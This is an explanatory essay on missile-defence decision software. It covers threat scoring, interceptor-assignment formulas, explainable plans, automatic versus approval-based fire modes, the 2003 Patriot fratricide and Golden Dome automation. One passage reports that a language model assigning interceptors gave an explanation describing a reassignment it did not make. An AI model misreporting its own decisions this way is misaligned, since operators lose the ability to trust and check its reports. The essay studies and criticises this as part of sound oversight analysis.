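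*A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) estimates when an object in level flight will reach a defended place by drawing a circle around the place and extending the object's course as a straight line. If the line crosses the circle, the time to arrival is the distance to the crossing point divided by the object's speed. For example, a cruise missile 40 km east and 3 km north of a site with a circle of 5 km radius, flying due west at 250 m/s, will enter the circle after 36 km, or 144 seconds. If its true heading is 3 degrees further north, it will miss the circle. A small change in the estimated heading can therefore add the site to the calculation or remove it.

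For a ballistic missile, the software projects the missile's path to the ground and draws an ellipse around the likely impact point, as Patriot does. A simple way to value the threat is to multiply the value of each place in the ellipse by the chance of hitting it, then add the results. If there is a 30 per cent chance of hitting a town valued at 10, and the rest of the ellipse is open fields valued at 0, the threat is worth 3. A few seconds later, the ellipse may have shrunk to lie entirely on the town or entirely on the fields, so the threat's value jumps to 10 or drops to 0 even though the missile hasn't changed course.

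Designers usually combine several factors through rules or weighted scores. A rule might rate a fast, low, close fighter as a high threat. A weighted score multiplies each factor by a number that expresses its importance. Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, use both on the same nine kinds of target and get conflicting results. Under their rules, a single fighter is a high threat and a tactical ballistic missile is a medium one. In their weighted ranking, the missile comes first and the fighter eighth, ahead of only a radar surveillance aircraft.

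The weights look wrong. When Sahni and Das compare the factors in pairs, intent counts twice as much as angle of attack, but in the final weights angle of attack has 38 per cent and intent less than 1 per cent. The tables of comparisons and final weights list the factors in different orders, so some weights may be beside the wrong factors. An officer who saw only the ranked list of threats could not have noticed this discrepancy, or that the scores for second to fifth place were close, all between 0.397 and 0.406.

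### The assignment formula

Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out the standard problem, which is to find the plan with the lowest expected loss:

**expected loss = Σ_i w_i × Π_j (1 − p_ij)^x_ij**

Here w_i is the value of threat i, often the value of what it would destroy. The probability that one interceptor of type j destroys threat i is p_ij, and x_ij is the number of those interceptors the defender fires at it. The product over all interceptor types (Π_j) is the probability that every shot at threat i misses, if the misses are independent. The formula multiplies that probability by the threat's value and sums the results over all threats (Σ_i).

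In a valid plan, each x_ij must be a whole number, and the total for each interceptor type cannot exceed the stock. If a launcher cannot reach a threat, or cannot reach it in time, the software sets p_ij to zero or rules out that pairing. A launcher can handle only a few engagements at once. Naeem and colleagues allow each weapon two threats, one being engaged and one waiting.

In an invented example, a battery has three identical interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. Threat A is heading for an air base valued at 10, and threat B for a town valued at 4.

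| Fired at A | Fired at B | Chance that A gets through | Chance that B gets through | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9% | 30% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 9% | 3.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.7% | 100% | 4.27 |

The first plan is the best. The first interceptor fired at A lowers the expected loss by 7, the second by 2.1 and the third by only 0.63, because the first two have probably destroyed A already. The first interceptor fired at B lowers the expected loss by 2.8. The three most useful shots are therefore two at A and one at B.

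### The values decide who is defended

The town's value of 4 is a judgment someone made, perhaps months before the attack. If they had chosen 0.8, the best plan would fire all three interceptors at A and leave the town undefended. The best plan changes at 0.9, where the first shot at B saves as much as the third shot at A. A ranked list would put A first and B second whether the value was 4 or 0.8.

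*Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework* (Truter, 2016) describes systems that typically use their threat scores as the values in this formula. The score then determines both a threat's place in the list and how many interceptors it gets. A commander's ranking of the places to defend is not enough, because the software also requires a figure for how much more the first place is worth than the second.

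The assumed kill probability also affects whether the town is defended. If an engineer lowered the estimate from 0.7 to 0.5, the value below which the town gets no interceptor would rise from 0.9 to 2.5. A town valued at 2 would then lose its protection.

Designers also have to choose between minimising the value of the threats that survive, as the formula does, and maximising the value of the places that survive, a distinction made by Naeem and colleagues. Suppose three missiles are heading for one base and a fourth for another. Each base is worth 10, any hit destroys it, and the defender has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success. If all four missiles have the same value, the formula may assign both interceptors to missiles in the group of three. The third missile in that group would still destroy the first base, and the fourth would destroy the second.

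A plan that maximises the value of surviving bases would fire both interceptors at the fourth missile and save the second base 91 per cent of the time, but leave the first base undefended. Naeem and colleagues say this approach is highly sensitive to uncertain data, which makes sense because it depends on knowing where each missile is heading.

*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) prescribes one firing policy for a defender who wants to clear an attack quickly or stop every threat by a deadline, and another for a defender who wants to make the most of the available interceptors. The crew therefore needs to see which aim the software is optimizing for.

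### Finding a good plan in time

A computer can easily try every plan for three interceptors and two threats, but with 20 different interceptors and 10 threats, there are 10^20 ways to assign each interceptor to a threat. The simplest shortcut is to take the threats in order of priority and give each the best interceptor still available. Naeem and colleagues wrote in 2009 that most semi-automated systems handled threats one at a time in roughly this way.

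Assigning the best interceptor to the highest-value threat first can give a poor result when launchers differ. Suppose threat A is worth 10 and threat B is worth 8. The first interceptor has a 0.9 chance of stopping A and a 0.8 chance of stopping B, while the second has a 0.8 chance against A but only 0.2 against B. The shortcut assigns the first interceptor to A and the second to B, which leaves an expected loss of 7.4. Swapping them reduces the loss to 3.6. However, an operator can easily follow the reason for each choice the shortcut makes.

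Exact methods consider all the threats together and find the best plan under the values they are given. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on a desktop computer in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*. With 400 interceptors and 400 threats, the methods took 0.5 to 10 seconds. One of the three slightly approximates the formula, but its result was almost identical. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid exact methods for a single battery. But solving time can vary a lot with the problem. For 2,500 threats, the fastest method needed 4.5 seconds with 2,500 interceptors and 114 seconds with 3,750. The system should therefore always have a usable plan ready in case the solver doesn't finish.

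Pytlak and colleagues also simulated attacks in which the software made a new plan after each of three rounds, based on which threats had survived. In the case with 400 of each, about 40 threats got through with or without replanning, but replanning cut their total value by nearly half. With replanning, the software stopped more of the valuable threats and let less valuable ones through instead.

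Pytlak and colleagues' model also fires every interceptor it has. In a test with 40 interceptors and 20 threats, an average of about half a threat remained after two rounds, but it still fired the last 13 or so interceptors. They suggest adding a penalty for each shot, as Norkin also does. In the example of the air base and the town, any penalty above 2.1 per shot would make the software keep the third interceptor.

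Heuristics search for a good plan without guaranteeing the best one. Truter, for instance, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising plans. Such a search can stop whenever time runs out, but it usually cannot show how far its plan is from the best. If an officer asks why the software chose one plan over a similar one, the reason may be that the search never tried the other.

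Pytlak and colleagues describe programs that learn to predict the future losses from a given position, so that they can compare firing an interceptor now with keeping it for later. Existing versions took hours of computation for problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 threats. Some use a neural network, which makes it hard to recover the reasons for a decision. Others add up a few weighted features, which a display could list.

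In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o mini, assign ten interceptors to ten simulated targets. It answered in one to two seconds, and the interceptors stopped every target, but classical methods performed about as well. The test was easy because the targets flew straight and a classical algorithm supplied the first assignment. The researchers also instructed the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better, so a program that repeated the first assignment might also have succeeded.

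In Autenrieb and Ostermann's sample response, the model's explanation describes a reassignment of two interceptors, but the assignment is identical to the previous one. This casts doubt on their claim that the model's decisions are interpretable. The prompt gives the priorities of the defended places as numbers, but nobody can look up how the model weighs them against distance and time. Autenrieb and Ostermann present this absence of preset weights as an advantage. A stronger model might make better assignments, but the software would still have to check its explanations against the plan.

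### Showing why the software prefers a plan

With a fast exact method, the software can explain a plan by changing one part of the problem, solving it again and comparing the results. Kurtz (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, notes that only a few works try to explain optimisation decisions, compared with the many on machine learning.

A natural way to explain the recommended plan is to compare it with another. *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) points out that this assumes the person asking already has an alternative in mind. An officer with ten seconds to decide probably doesn't, so the software should choose one. It should skip trivial alternatives, such as swapping two identical launchers, and show the best plan that protects at least one place better or worse than the recommended plan does.

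The officer also needs to know what would change the recommendation. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) describes a way to find the smallest change in a situation that would make a given alternative better than the current decision, or the best option overall. Its test problems come from operations management, but the idea also applies here. In the example of the air base and the town, the recommended plan is no longer the best if the town's value falls below 0.9 or rises above 10, or if the kill probability falls below about 37 per cent.

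*CF-OPT* (2024) warns that a naive search for such changes can produce implausible situations when the decision depends on a learned model. For missile defence, the search should be limited to changes that could happen, such as a different impact point within the ellipse or a launcher failure.

For the same example, with a third missile added that is heading for open ground, the screen could show:

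| Item | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Recommended plan | Two interceptors at A, one at B |
| Ranking and main reasons | A: air base, high value, impact in 70 s. B: town, lower value, impact in 85 s |
| Chance that each gets through | A 9%, B 30% |
| Best alternative | One at A, two at B: A 30%, B 9% |
| Interceptors left afterwards | None |
| Left alone | C: expected to land in open ground |
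| What would change the plan | A much lower or higher value for the town, or much less reliable interceptors |

Truter recommends a ranked threat list, a history of each threat's score and a breakdown of the factors behind that score. He would show the scores as bars or as low, medium and high, because exact numbers look more precise than they are. He took these guidelines from earlier research, much of it naval, and left testing with operators to future work.

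Broad categories are sensible for a score, but they can hide the most important change in the example. A town valued at 4 and a town valued at 0.8 might both appear as "low", although only the first gets an interceptor. The display should therefore also show what the plan means for each place, such as a 30 per cent chance that a missile gets through to a town, which an officer can judge much more easily than an expected loss of 1.2.

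The screen also has to show why an object is not being engaged. It may be about to land harmlessly, no launcher may be able to reach it, or an operator may have excluded it. The software may also have assigned the interceptor to a higher-priority threat. Those priorities depend on someone's value judgement, so the screen should clearly mark the threats passed over for this reason and name the places at risk. In one test by Pytlak and colleagues, 20 interceptors faced 80 threats and 62 threats got through. A crew could not read 62 separate entries, so the display would have to group them by reason and place.

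### Letting the crew change the plan

An officer who disagrees with a plan needs to be able to change what the software is trying to do. Four controls cover most cases, and each corresponds to a change in the formula or its limits:

| Control | What it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder | The values of the threats | Placing B above A sends two interceptors at B and one at A |
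| Exclude | Which threats may receive interceptors | Excluding B sends all three at A |
| Protect | The minimum chance of stopping a threat | Requiring 90% for B takes two interceptors and leaves one for A |
| Reserve | The number of interceptors available | Keeping one back leaves one for each threat |

When the officer moves B above A, the new order does not specify how much more B is worth. The software must assign a number to that difference, and the officer should be able to see and change it.

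An exclusion, like a corrected label, should stay in place until someone removes it.

A battery may be unable to protect a place to the required level. In the example, a 90 per cent chance of stopping each threat would take two interceptors per threat, or four in total, but the battery has only three. The software should show the officer that no plan meets both requirements and how close the best one comes.

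In the example, keeping one interceptor in reserve doubles the expected loss, from 2.1 to 4.2. Keeping the reserve may still be wise if another attack is likely. The basic formula includes only the threats already on the list, so the person with the best intelligence about what may come next should decide whether to keep one.

Every control that changes the engagement plan should preview the new plan before it takes effect. For example, an officer who protects a town by reassigning an interceptor from an air base may not be looking at the air base at the time, and so may not notice that its defence is weaker.

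### Plans that change while someone is reading them

Radar updates constantly change the predicted impact points, times and kill probabilities. If the software makes a new plan every second or two, the officer may never finish reading one. Suppose threat A is worth 10 and the estimate for threat B moves between 9.9 and 10.1. The best plan switches between sending two interceptors at A and two at B. At 10.1, the switch reduces the expected loss by only about half a per cent, far too little to justify making the officer start reading again.

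The software could keep its current plan unless a new one is better by a set margin, such as 10 per cent. By the software's own estimate, the best available plan would then be better than the current one by no more than that margin, and the crew would have more time to think. The rule needs exceptions for changes that make the plan unusable or unsafe, for instance when a launcher fails or a target turns out to be friendly. When the plan changes, the screen should highlight the difference so the officer doesn't have to compare two full lists.

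It is less clear how many plans the interface should offer. Roux and van Vuuren argue that operators decide quickly and confidently when one plan is clearly superior, but take longer when several are good or several are poor. They would let the operator decide whether to see one plan or several. They base their argument on earlier literature and report no experiment of their own.

The number of plans shown should probably depend on the time remaining rather than on a fixed preference. An officer with ten seconds could see one recommendation and one line on the best alternative. An officer with 50 seconds has time to compare two or three plans, as long as each gives up something different. In the example, one plan could favour the air base, another could favour the town, and a third could keep an interceptor in reserve.

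## Giving, withholding and delegating permission to fire

A firing plan needs permission from whoever holds engagement authority, which may be the officer at the console, the battalion or a distant headquarters. The holder can approve shots one at a time or let the software fire within agreed limits. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are a simple version of that choice.

If the operator does nothing, the battery holds fire in semi-automatic mode and shoots in automatic mode. An operator who responds in time can get the same outcome in either mode, because withholding approval and vetoing a shot both stop it. The choice of mode therefore matters most when the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because they are busy with another track or still checking this one's identity.

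### Which default costs less

Suppose the software's recommendation to fire is right with probability r. If nobody answers in semi-automatic mode, the defender lets a real threat through with probability r. If nobody answers in automatic mode, the battery fires at the wrong object with probability 1 − r. Requiring approval is better when:

**(1 − r) × cost of a wrong shot > r × cost of a missed threat**

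At r = 0.95, the software is right 19 times for every time it is wrong. Requiring approval to fire is then the better default only if a wrong shot is more than 19 times as harmful as a missed threat.

The harm depends on what the battery might hit and what it is defending. The table, which is based on the Tornado, Iran Air and Dhahran cases, covers only deaths and assumes that an interceptor is as likely to hit the wrong target as the right one.

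| Deaths from a wrong shot | Deaths from a missed threat | Approval is better if recommendations are right less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Tornado) | 28 (Scud hits a barracks) | 7% |
| 290 (airliner) | 28 (Scud hits a barracks) | 91% |
| 290 (airliner) | 2 (missile hits a nearly empty area) | 99.3% |

In the earlier illustration, a "hostile" label was right about 2 per cent of the time on an ordinary day, with the traffic over Iraq in 2003, and 99 per cent of the time in a heavy raid. Suppose the software recommended firing at everything it labelled hostile. By the first row, approval would be better on the ordinary day and automatic fire would be better in the raid. By the third row, approval would be better even in the raid, though only slightly.

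Bertuccelli asked why Patriot crews kept using automatic mode with a radar known for false targets. He estimated that a missed missile could kill thousands of people and a wrong shot fewer than ten. If a missed missile kills 1,000 people and a wrong shot kills 10, automatic fire is the better default as long as at least about 1 per cent of recommendations are right. That may explain the crews' preference, but an attack that kills thousands would be much worse than the one at Dhahran.

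The comparison assumes that operators who respond in time respond correctly. It still holds if they make some mistakes, as long as they respond equally often and equally well in both modes. That is doubtful, because semi-automatic mode forces someone to look at each proposed shot. Suppose operators fail to respond in time to 10 per cent of proposals in semi-automatic mode and 50 per cent in automatic mode. At r = 0.95, a wrong shot then has to be only 3.8 times as bad as a missed threat for semi-automatic mode to be better.

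If an operator approves everything, the only wrong shots that approval prevents are those the operator was too slow to approve.

A veto also has to be usable. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes the operator of Crotale NG, a French short-range system, as having a "time-restricted veto" and lists a response time of six seconds. The description it quotes in support mentions only an option to override the software's choice of sensor, which would not by itself stop a shot.

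The formula has no term for how often operators run out of time, so the same default is better whether they miss 5 per cent of deadlines or 95 per cent. A badly chosen default does more harm when operators miss more deadlines, but a shortage of time is not in itself a reason to choose automatic fire. That choice has to depend on how reliable the recommendations are and how much harm each of the two possible errors would do.

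### Too many threats to approve

A saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once, usually favours automatic fire, because most of the tracks are real threats and each one the defence misses may hit something valuable.

Bertuccelli estimates that an officer needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, its predicted impact point and the object's identity. If 20 missiles must be engaged within a minute, and the battery has enough interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success, an officer taking 10 seconds per shot can approve only six, which would stop about four missiles. Automatic fire would stop about 14. If 99 per cent of the system's recommendations are right, the other 14 shots, which would go unchecked, include on average 0.14 at a wrong target. Requiring the officer to approve every shot would avoid that risk but let about ten more missiles through.

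John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years at the Army Research Laboratory, is a sharp critic of how the Army used the system's automatic mode. But in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he accepts that a saturation attack clearly requires a high level of automation. He adds that switching to automatic mode is not enough if operators stay "too closely on-the-loop", distrusting the software and restricting it too much. An officer who keeps vetoing shots to check them would recreate the queue that automatic mode was supposed to remove.

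A system could also let the officer approve a group of tracks. One decision might cover 15 missiles that rose from the same area on similar steep arcs, while the two tracks that don't match would each need individual approval. Group approval takes longer than automatic fire but far less time than 15 separate decisions, and it keeps a returning aircraft out of the group unless the software has also got its path wrong.

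### Safeguard's logic in Patriot

Patriot gave its crews little of that kind of control. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational US ballistic missile defence system, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once it had permission to fire, the computer fought most of the battle itself. Hawley considers that reasonable, because few other objects fly there and a nuclear defender will tolerate a great deal of risk. In terms of the formula, recommendations were likely to be right and a missed threat could destroy a city. Patriot inherited this logic without the conditions that had justified it. It works much lower down, among friendly aircraft, airliners and clutter, where both the probability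 that a recommendation is right and the consequences of error are different.

Hawley describes the result as mostly all or nothing. Patriot's automatic mode has few decision leverage points, his term for places where an operator can influence the system's engagement logic. Examples would be controls for excluding a track, closing a sector to automatic fire, or requiring approval for a single class of target. Without such controls, a crew that distrusts one kind of label must either let the computer control every shot or control every shot itself. Some narrower delegation is possible, since the batteries in the 2003 case below were in an automatic mode meant specifically for ballistic missiles.

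Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and units were at first instructed not to use it. The Army changed its mind because of the 1991 Gulf War, in which ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in every step and automatic mode appeared to work. Hawley heard of close calls with friendly aircraft, and batteries in automatic mode had wasted missiles on false targets, but the Army was proud of the system and began to trust it too much.

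*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002. For ballistic missiles, the guidance gave the shortage of time as the reason. The formula shows that this reason is incomplete without an estimate of how often the software will be wrong.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley explains how a precaution against automatic fire led to the interceptor being launched automatically.

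After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in March, commanders wanted a second check before anyone fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. The software could still track and select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Then the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that an unusual arrangement of radars in the field may have contributed.

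The tactical director, at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the system already had a track that qualified as a target. The director either did not know this or forgot it, and the first available launcher fired.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight. Hawley thinks the interceptor looked for the ballistic missile, found nothing and locked on to the F/A-18, which was nearby. This explanation is less certain than the rest. CNAS gives it as a possibility, but cites Hawley and reports that Army investigators still did not know why the interceptor hit that aircraft.

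The official finding was also different. In The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command says that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. That would mean a real aircraft was misidentified, whereas Hawley describes a track with no object behind it. If interference had created a false track near the aircraft's position, people might later describe the same event in either way. The agreement of the three posts would not settle which account is right, because they may have shared one track over the data link. In both accounts, the software had classified the track as a ballistic missile, and the order to make the launchers ready removed the last obstacle to firing.

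The danger lay in the combination of two settings:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Semi-automatic mode** | No shot | No shot until an operator approves it |
| **Automatic mode** | No shot | The battery fires at any track that qualifies |

The order "ready" tells the crew to prepare the launchers in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it causes them to fire if there is a qualifying track. Commanders had turned the control for the launchers' status into the permission to shoot without changing its name, and the director understood its purpose to be the same as before. Leaving the launchers ready and switching to semi-automatic mode would have allowed a second look without giving one order two meanings.

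The interface had to show unmistakably that this order would cause the batteries to fire. Before the order took effect, the director's screen could have shown "Batteries in automatic. One track qualifies. Making launchers ready will fire at it." A standard "Are you sure?" would have been useless, because the director did want the launchers ready. The software could also have offered the command the director intended, "make ready and hold fire", which would have switched the batteries to semi-automatic mode before changing the launchers' status.

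The batteries' consoles should show the same warning. A director may give an order by voice, which software at the battalion cannot intercept, so the soldier who carries it out also needs to see the consequence.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and based on hindsight, since the crews had acted as their training and commanders had encouraged them to.

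The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded by barring them from engaging anything, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came. The battery's permission to fire had gone from nearly unlimited to almost none, again with no intermediate level. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place.

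### Rules set in advance on Aegis ships

Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes and many later US warships, breaks the permission into smaller parts. Its crews use "doctrines", which are rules that they switch on in advance. Kahn and colleagues list five:

| Doctrine | What the software does when it is on |
|---|---|
| IFF | Queries aircraft within a chosen area |
| Identification | Labels tracks by position, speed, course and IFF |
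| Drop-Track | Removes tracks that meet set criteria for clutter |
| Auto SM | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew, who fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet set parameters unless someone halts it |

The crew can use the identification doctrines separately or together, so it can let the software label tracks while keeping the decision to fire, or label tracks by hand and have automatic fire available.

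In a hypothetical case, a crew that fears low-flying cruise missiles might permit automatic fire at any track below 100 metres that is closing on the ship at more than 200 m/s. This rule would not cover an airliner climbing through 13,500 feet, whatever its label. It also would not cover a missile diving from high altitude, so the crew would need a separate rule for such missiles or would have to approve those shots themselves.

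Writing such a rule lets the crew make the judgement at a quieter time, when they can consider which friendly and civilian aircraft might meet its conditions. Software could help by running a proposed rule against the past week's recorded traffic and listing every aircraft the system would have fired at. If the list includes a daily helicopter flight, the crew can change the rule before switching it on.

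The Drop-Track doctrine needs similar care even though it never fires a weapon. Automatically removing a track from the display is in effect a decision that nobody needs to consider it. The crew should be able to see how many tracks the doctrine has removed and restore them.

Kahn and colleagues consider Aegis and Patriot very similar in function and say both fire automatically only at threats that meet set parameters. This seems to conflict with Hawley's description of an all-or-nothing mode, but both can be right, because the crew may not be able to change those parameters easily or finely. The criteria that misclassified a Tornado as a missile were also parameters, and they were broad.

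Kahn and colleagues put more weight on the habits of the Navy and the Army. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Army tended to rely on the computer. The Navy's approach did not prevent the crew of the Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655.

A human procedure can have a dangerous default too. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual under which crews must get other units to check an aircraft that gives no IFF reply. If time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". For an aircraft whose transponder has failed, this instruction works much like automatic mode, because crews presume the aircraft is hostile unless someone finds out more in time.

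### Putting limits on a permission

Whoever delegates permission to software can limit it in several ways at once, for instance to ballistic missiles from the north-east, until 06:30, for at most four shots. Each limit guards against a different failure and has its own price:

| Limit | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat type | Automatic fire at whole classes of object, such as aircraft | Gives no protection if the label is wrong |
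| Sector | Fire across friendly return routes or airliners' corridors | A threat from another direction needs approval |
| Time | A permission that outlasts the attack it was meant for | It may lapse in the middle of a raid |
| Number of shots | A fault that makes the battery fire again and again | The battery may stop while real threats are still coming |

A limit by threat type is the most natural one to set, but it is the weakest when the software misclassifies an object. The batteries in April 2003 had permission to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, and the false track met that condition. Limits on time and number of shots don't depend on the software's classification, so they still hold when it is wrong. A sector limit also holds in that case, but it can't be relied on if the object's reported position is wrong.

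Some weapons have a sector limit built in. Watts and Bode describe Goalkeeper, a Dutch-made gun that defends ships at close range. It searches, selects and fires by itself, then moves on to the next target, but it reaches only about 2 km, so it can hit a wrong target only if that target comes very close. Patriot's interceptors reach much further, so its crew has to set the boundaries that Goalkeeper's short range provides.

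The limit on shots restricts how many times an automated system can repeat a mistake. CNAS argues that people make different mistakes in the same situation, whereas identical software can make the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur. An operator who has to approve each shot can stop after one bad engagement, but automatic fire can continue until the launchers are empty.

Suppose a fault causes a wrong shot every ten seconds, and the crew needs 45 seconds to notice and switch the mode. If the first shot comes at the start, the battery fires five times before they stop it. A limit of two shots would prevent three of those. But if ten batteries run the same software and meet the same interference, a limit of two for each still permits 20 wrong shots. A commander who worries about such faults should also set a limit for the whole battalion.

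In a real raid, a two-shot limit would delay the third shot. The system should therefore request a renewal before firing the last permitted shot, and show the officer what it has already fired at and whether an independent sensor also detected those targets. Each renewal then lets the officer check the software's decisions as well as limit its firing.

Armies already use weapons control statuses to limit when human crews may fire. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything not identified as friendly; under "weapons tight", only at targets identified as hostile; and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, proposes that the responsible commander should set the same statuses for autonomous weapons and answer for the consequences. This would make it clear who is responsible, and officers already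 know the terms. But a status specifies how certain an identification has to be, not whether a person has to confirm it, so a battery on "weapons tight" can still fire automatically at a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile.

Bertuccelli describes a status panel in the Patriot shelter that shows the defence condition, attack warnings and weapons control. A crew needs to see the engagement mode next to this information, because the same status has a different effect in each mode.

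### What every console has to show about permission

In 2003 the director, the batteries and their launchers were parts of one decision, but the person who gave the order did not have the whole of it in mind. Four pieces of information would have to appear at every level of command:

| Information | Example for a battalion director |
|---|---|
| Current mode at each level | Batteries A and C: automatic, ballistic missiles only. Battery B: approval required |
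| Who holds authority | Ballistic missiles: battalion. Aircraft: Air Force controller only |
| Consequence of the next action | Making C's launchers ready will fire at track 52 |
| When permission lapses | In 4 min 10 s, or after two more shots. Then: approval required |

The screen must show the mode that the battery reports, and the age of that report, rather than the mode the battalion last ordered, because an order may get lost or a crew may change the setting by hand. CNAS describes a misleading indicator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and its indicator light also failed. The operators did not discover the open valve for two hours and 20 minutes.

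Authority to fire can also change during an engagement. If a controller permits a battery to fire at one aircraft, the console should show which aircraft the permission covers and cancel it when that engagement ends. Otherwise, the crew might mistake it for general permission to fire. If the controller does not answer a request, the console should show that it is still open, because the crew could otherwise mistake silence for consent.

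The software can predict an action's effect by applying it to a copy of the current settings and checking whether anything would fire. This catches combinations of settings that nobody thought to list in a manual. If the software showed a warning for every routine change, crews would learn to dismiss the warnings. It should interrupt only when an action would cause a launch or allow one without further approval, and otherwise show the result beside the control.

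When permission for automatic fire lapses, the battery should normally revert to requiring approval. The officer needs a warning early enough to renew the permission, and the display should highlight any track that the battery would have engaged automatically but now won't engage without approval. During a raid, a battery that stops firing for an administrative reason could be as dangerous as one that fires too freely.

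### Golden Dome and the setting that moves

The United States now plans to increase automation as an attack develops. On 14 September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told a conference that its command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become steadily more automated "as the threat accelerates". In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026), Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, compare this to a slider and ask who moves it.

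Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argues that command and control against hypersonic salvos and massed missile attacks has to work without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

The case for delegating permission to fire is strong for interceptors in orbit. They can hit a rising missile only while its engines burn, so even a 30-second pause seriously weakens the defence, according to the American Physical Society's figures. A large attack might also involve hundreds of launches at once. Few airliners or friendly jets could be mistaken for targets at those heights, which makes this tier more like Safeguard than Patriot. A wrong shot could still hit a civilian space launch or worsen a crisis, and Gopalaswamy and Dant raise the possibility of mistaking debris for a launch.

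The same logic may also be used outside space. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the system could migrate to US forces overseas, which defend bases with friendly aircraft and airliners overhead. If the settings moved with the software, the Army could repeat what it did when it gave Patriot Safeguard's logic. Any transfer should therefore start with a fresh estimate of how often recommendations would be right in the new location and how much harm a wrong shot would do there.

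"As the threat accelerates" could mean at least three things: real threats make up a larger share of the tracks, each missed threat does more harm, or people have less time. By the formula above, only the first two are reasons to move towards automatic fire. A single fast object on a quiet day leaves very little time, but it may well be an error, so holding fire could still be the better default.

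The evidence for moving the setting must also come from outside the software that the setting controls. If the system became more automatic after counting ten hostile tracks, a fault that labelled ten friendly aircraft as hostile would also remove from the decision the people who might have noticed the error. Launches detected by infrared satellites and confirmed by a separate radar would be much better evidence, provided that the same classification program does not produce both results.

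Gopalaswamy and Dant note that an adversary might learn what moves the slider. The adversary could then use cheap decoys to push the system into automatic fire and make it waste interceptors, or keep a raid just below the threshold so that every shot still needs approval. Keeping the exact thresholds secret would make this harder, and varying them might help. But operators have to know the thresholds to tell whether a change is correct.

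A named commander could hold the right to raise the setting, with a second person able to lower it at once. Lowering is deliberately easier because people can still fire after a mistaken move towards approval, although in a heavy raid that mistake could mean many missed interceptions. If the setting has to change faster than any commander can act, the rule that changes it is itself a delegated permission and needs the same limits on sector, time and shots. That permission should also expire, so that the system stays automatic after the attack only if someone decides it should.

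Gopalaswamy and Dant want rules written and rehearsed long before anyone needs them. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds with no person involved. It shows that people can work out in peacetime the rules for fast decisions. But the success of automatic warnings is little guide to how reliable automatic fire would have to be, because a false launch may kill someone, whereas a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

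A search of the programme's contract awards found awards for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rule that connects sensor to shooter or for a test of it. Such a rule may still exist. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* reports that Guetlein has briefed companies on the architecture only in classified meetings and defends the secrecy as necessary. Outsiders cannot yet tell who would change the setting or on what evidence.

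Golden Dome's director says its command and control is meant to be a "glue layer" on top of the other tactical command systems (Defense Daily, *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*). A change in that layer could therefore alter what happens at a console even if its display looks the same, and the crews will have to know about it. If the top layer can release shots from a battery, the battery's mode indicator has to show the combined effect of both layers.

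When a setting changes, every affected console should sound an alert and show the new rule in plain words, the reason for the change and the name of whoever ordered it. The system should also keep a record that investigators can replay. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns that software already acts on rules written months earlier, and does so before any accountable person can reconstruct its decisions.

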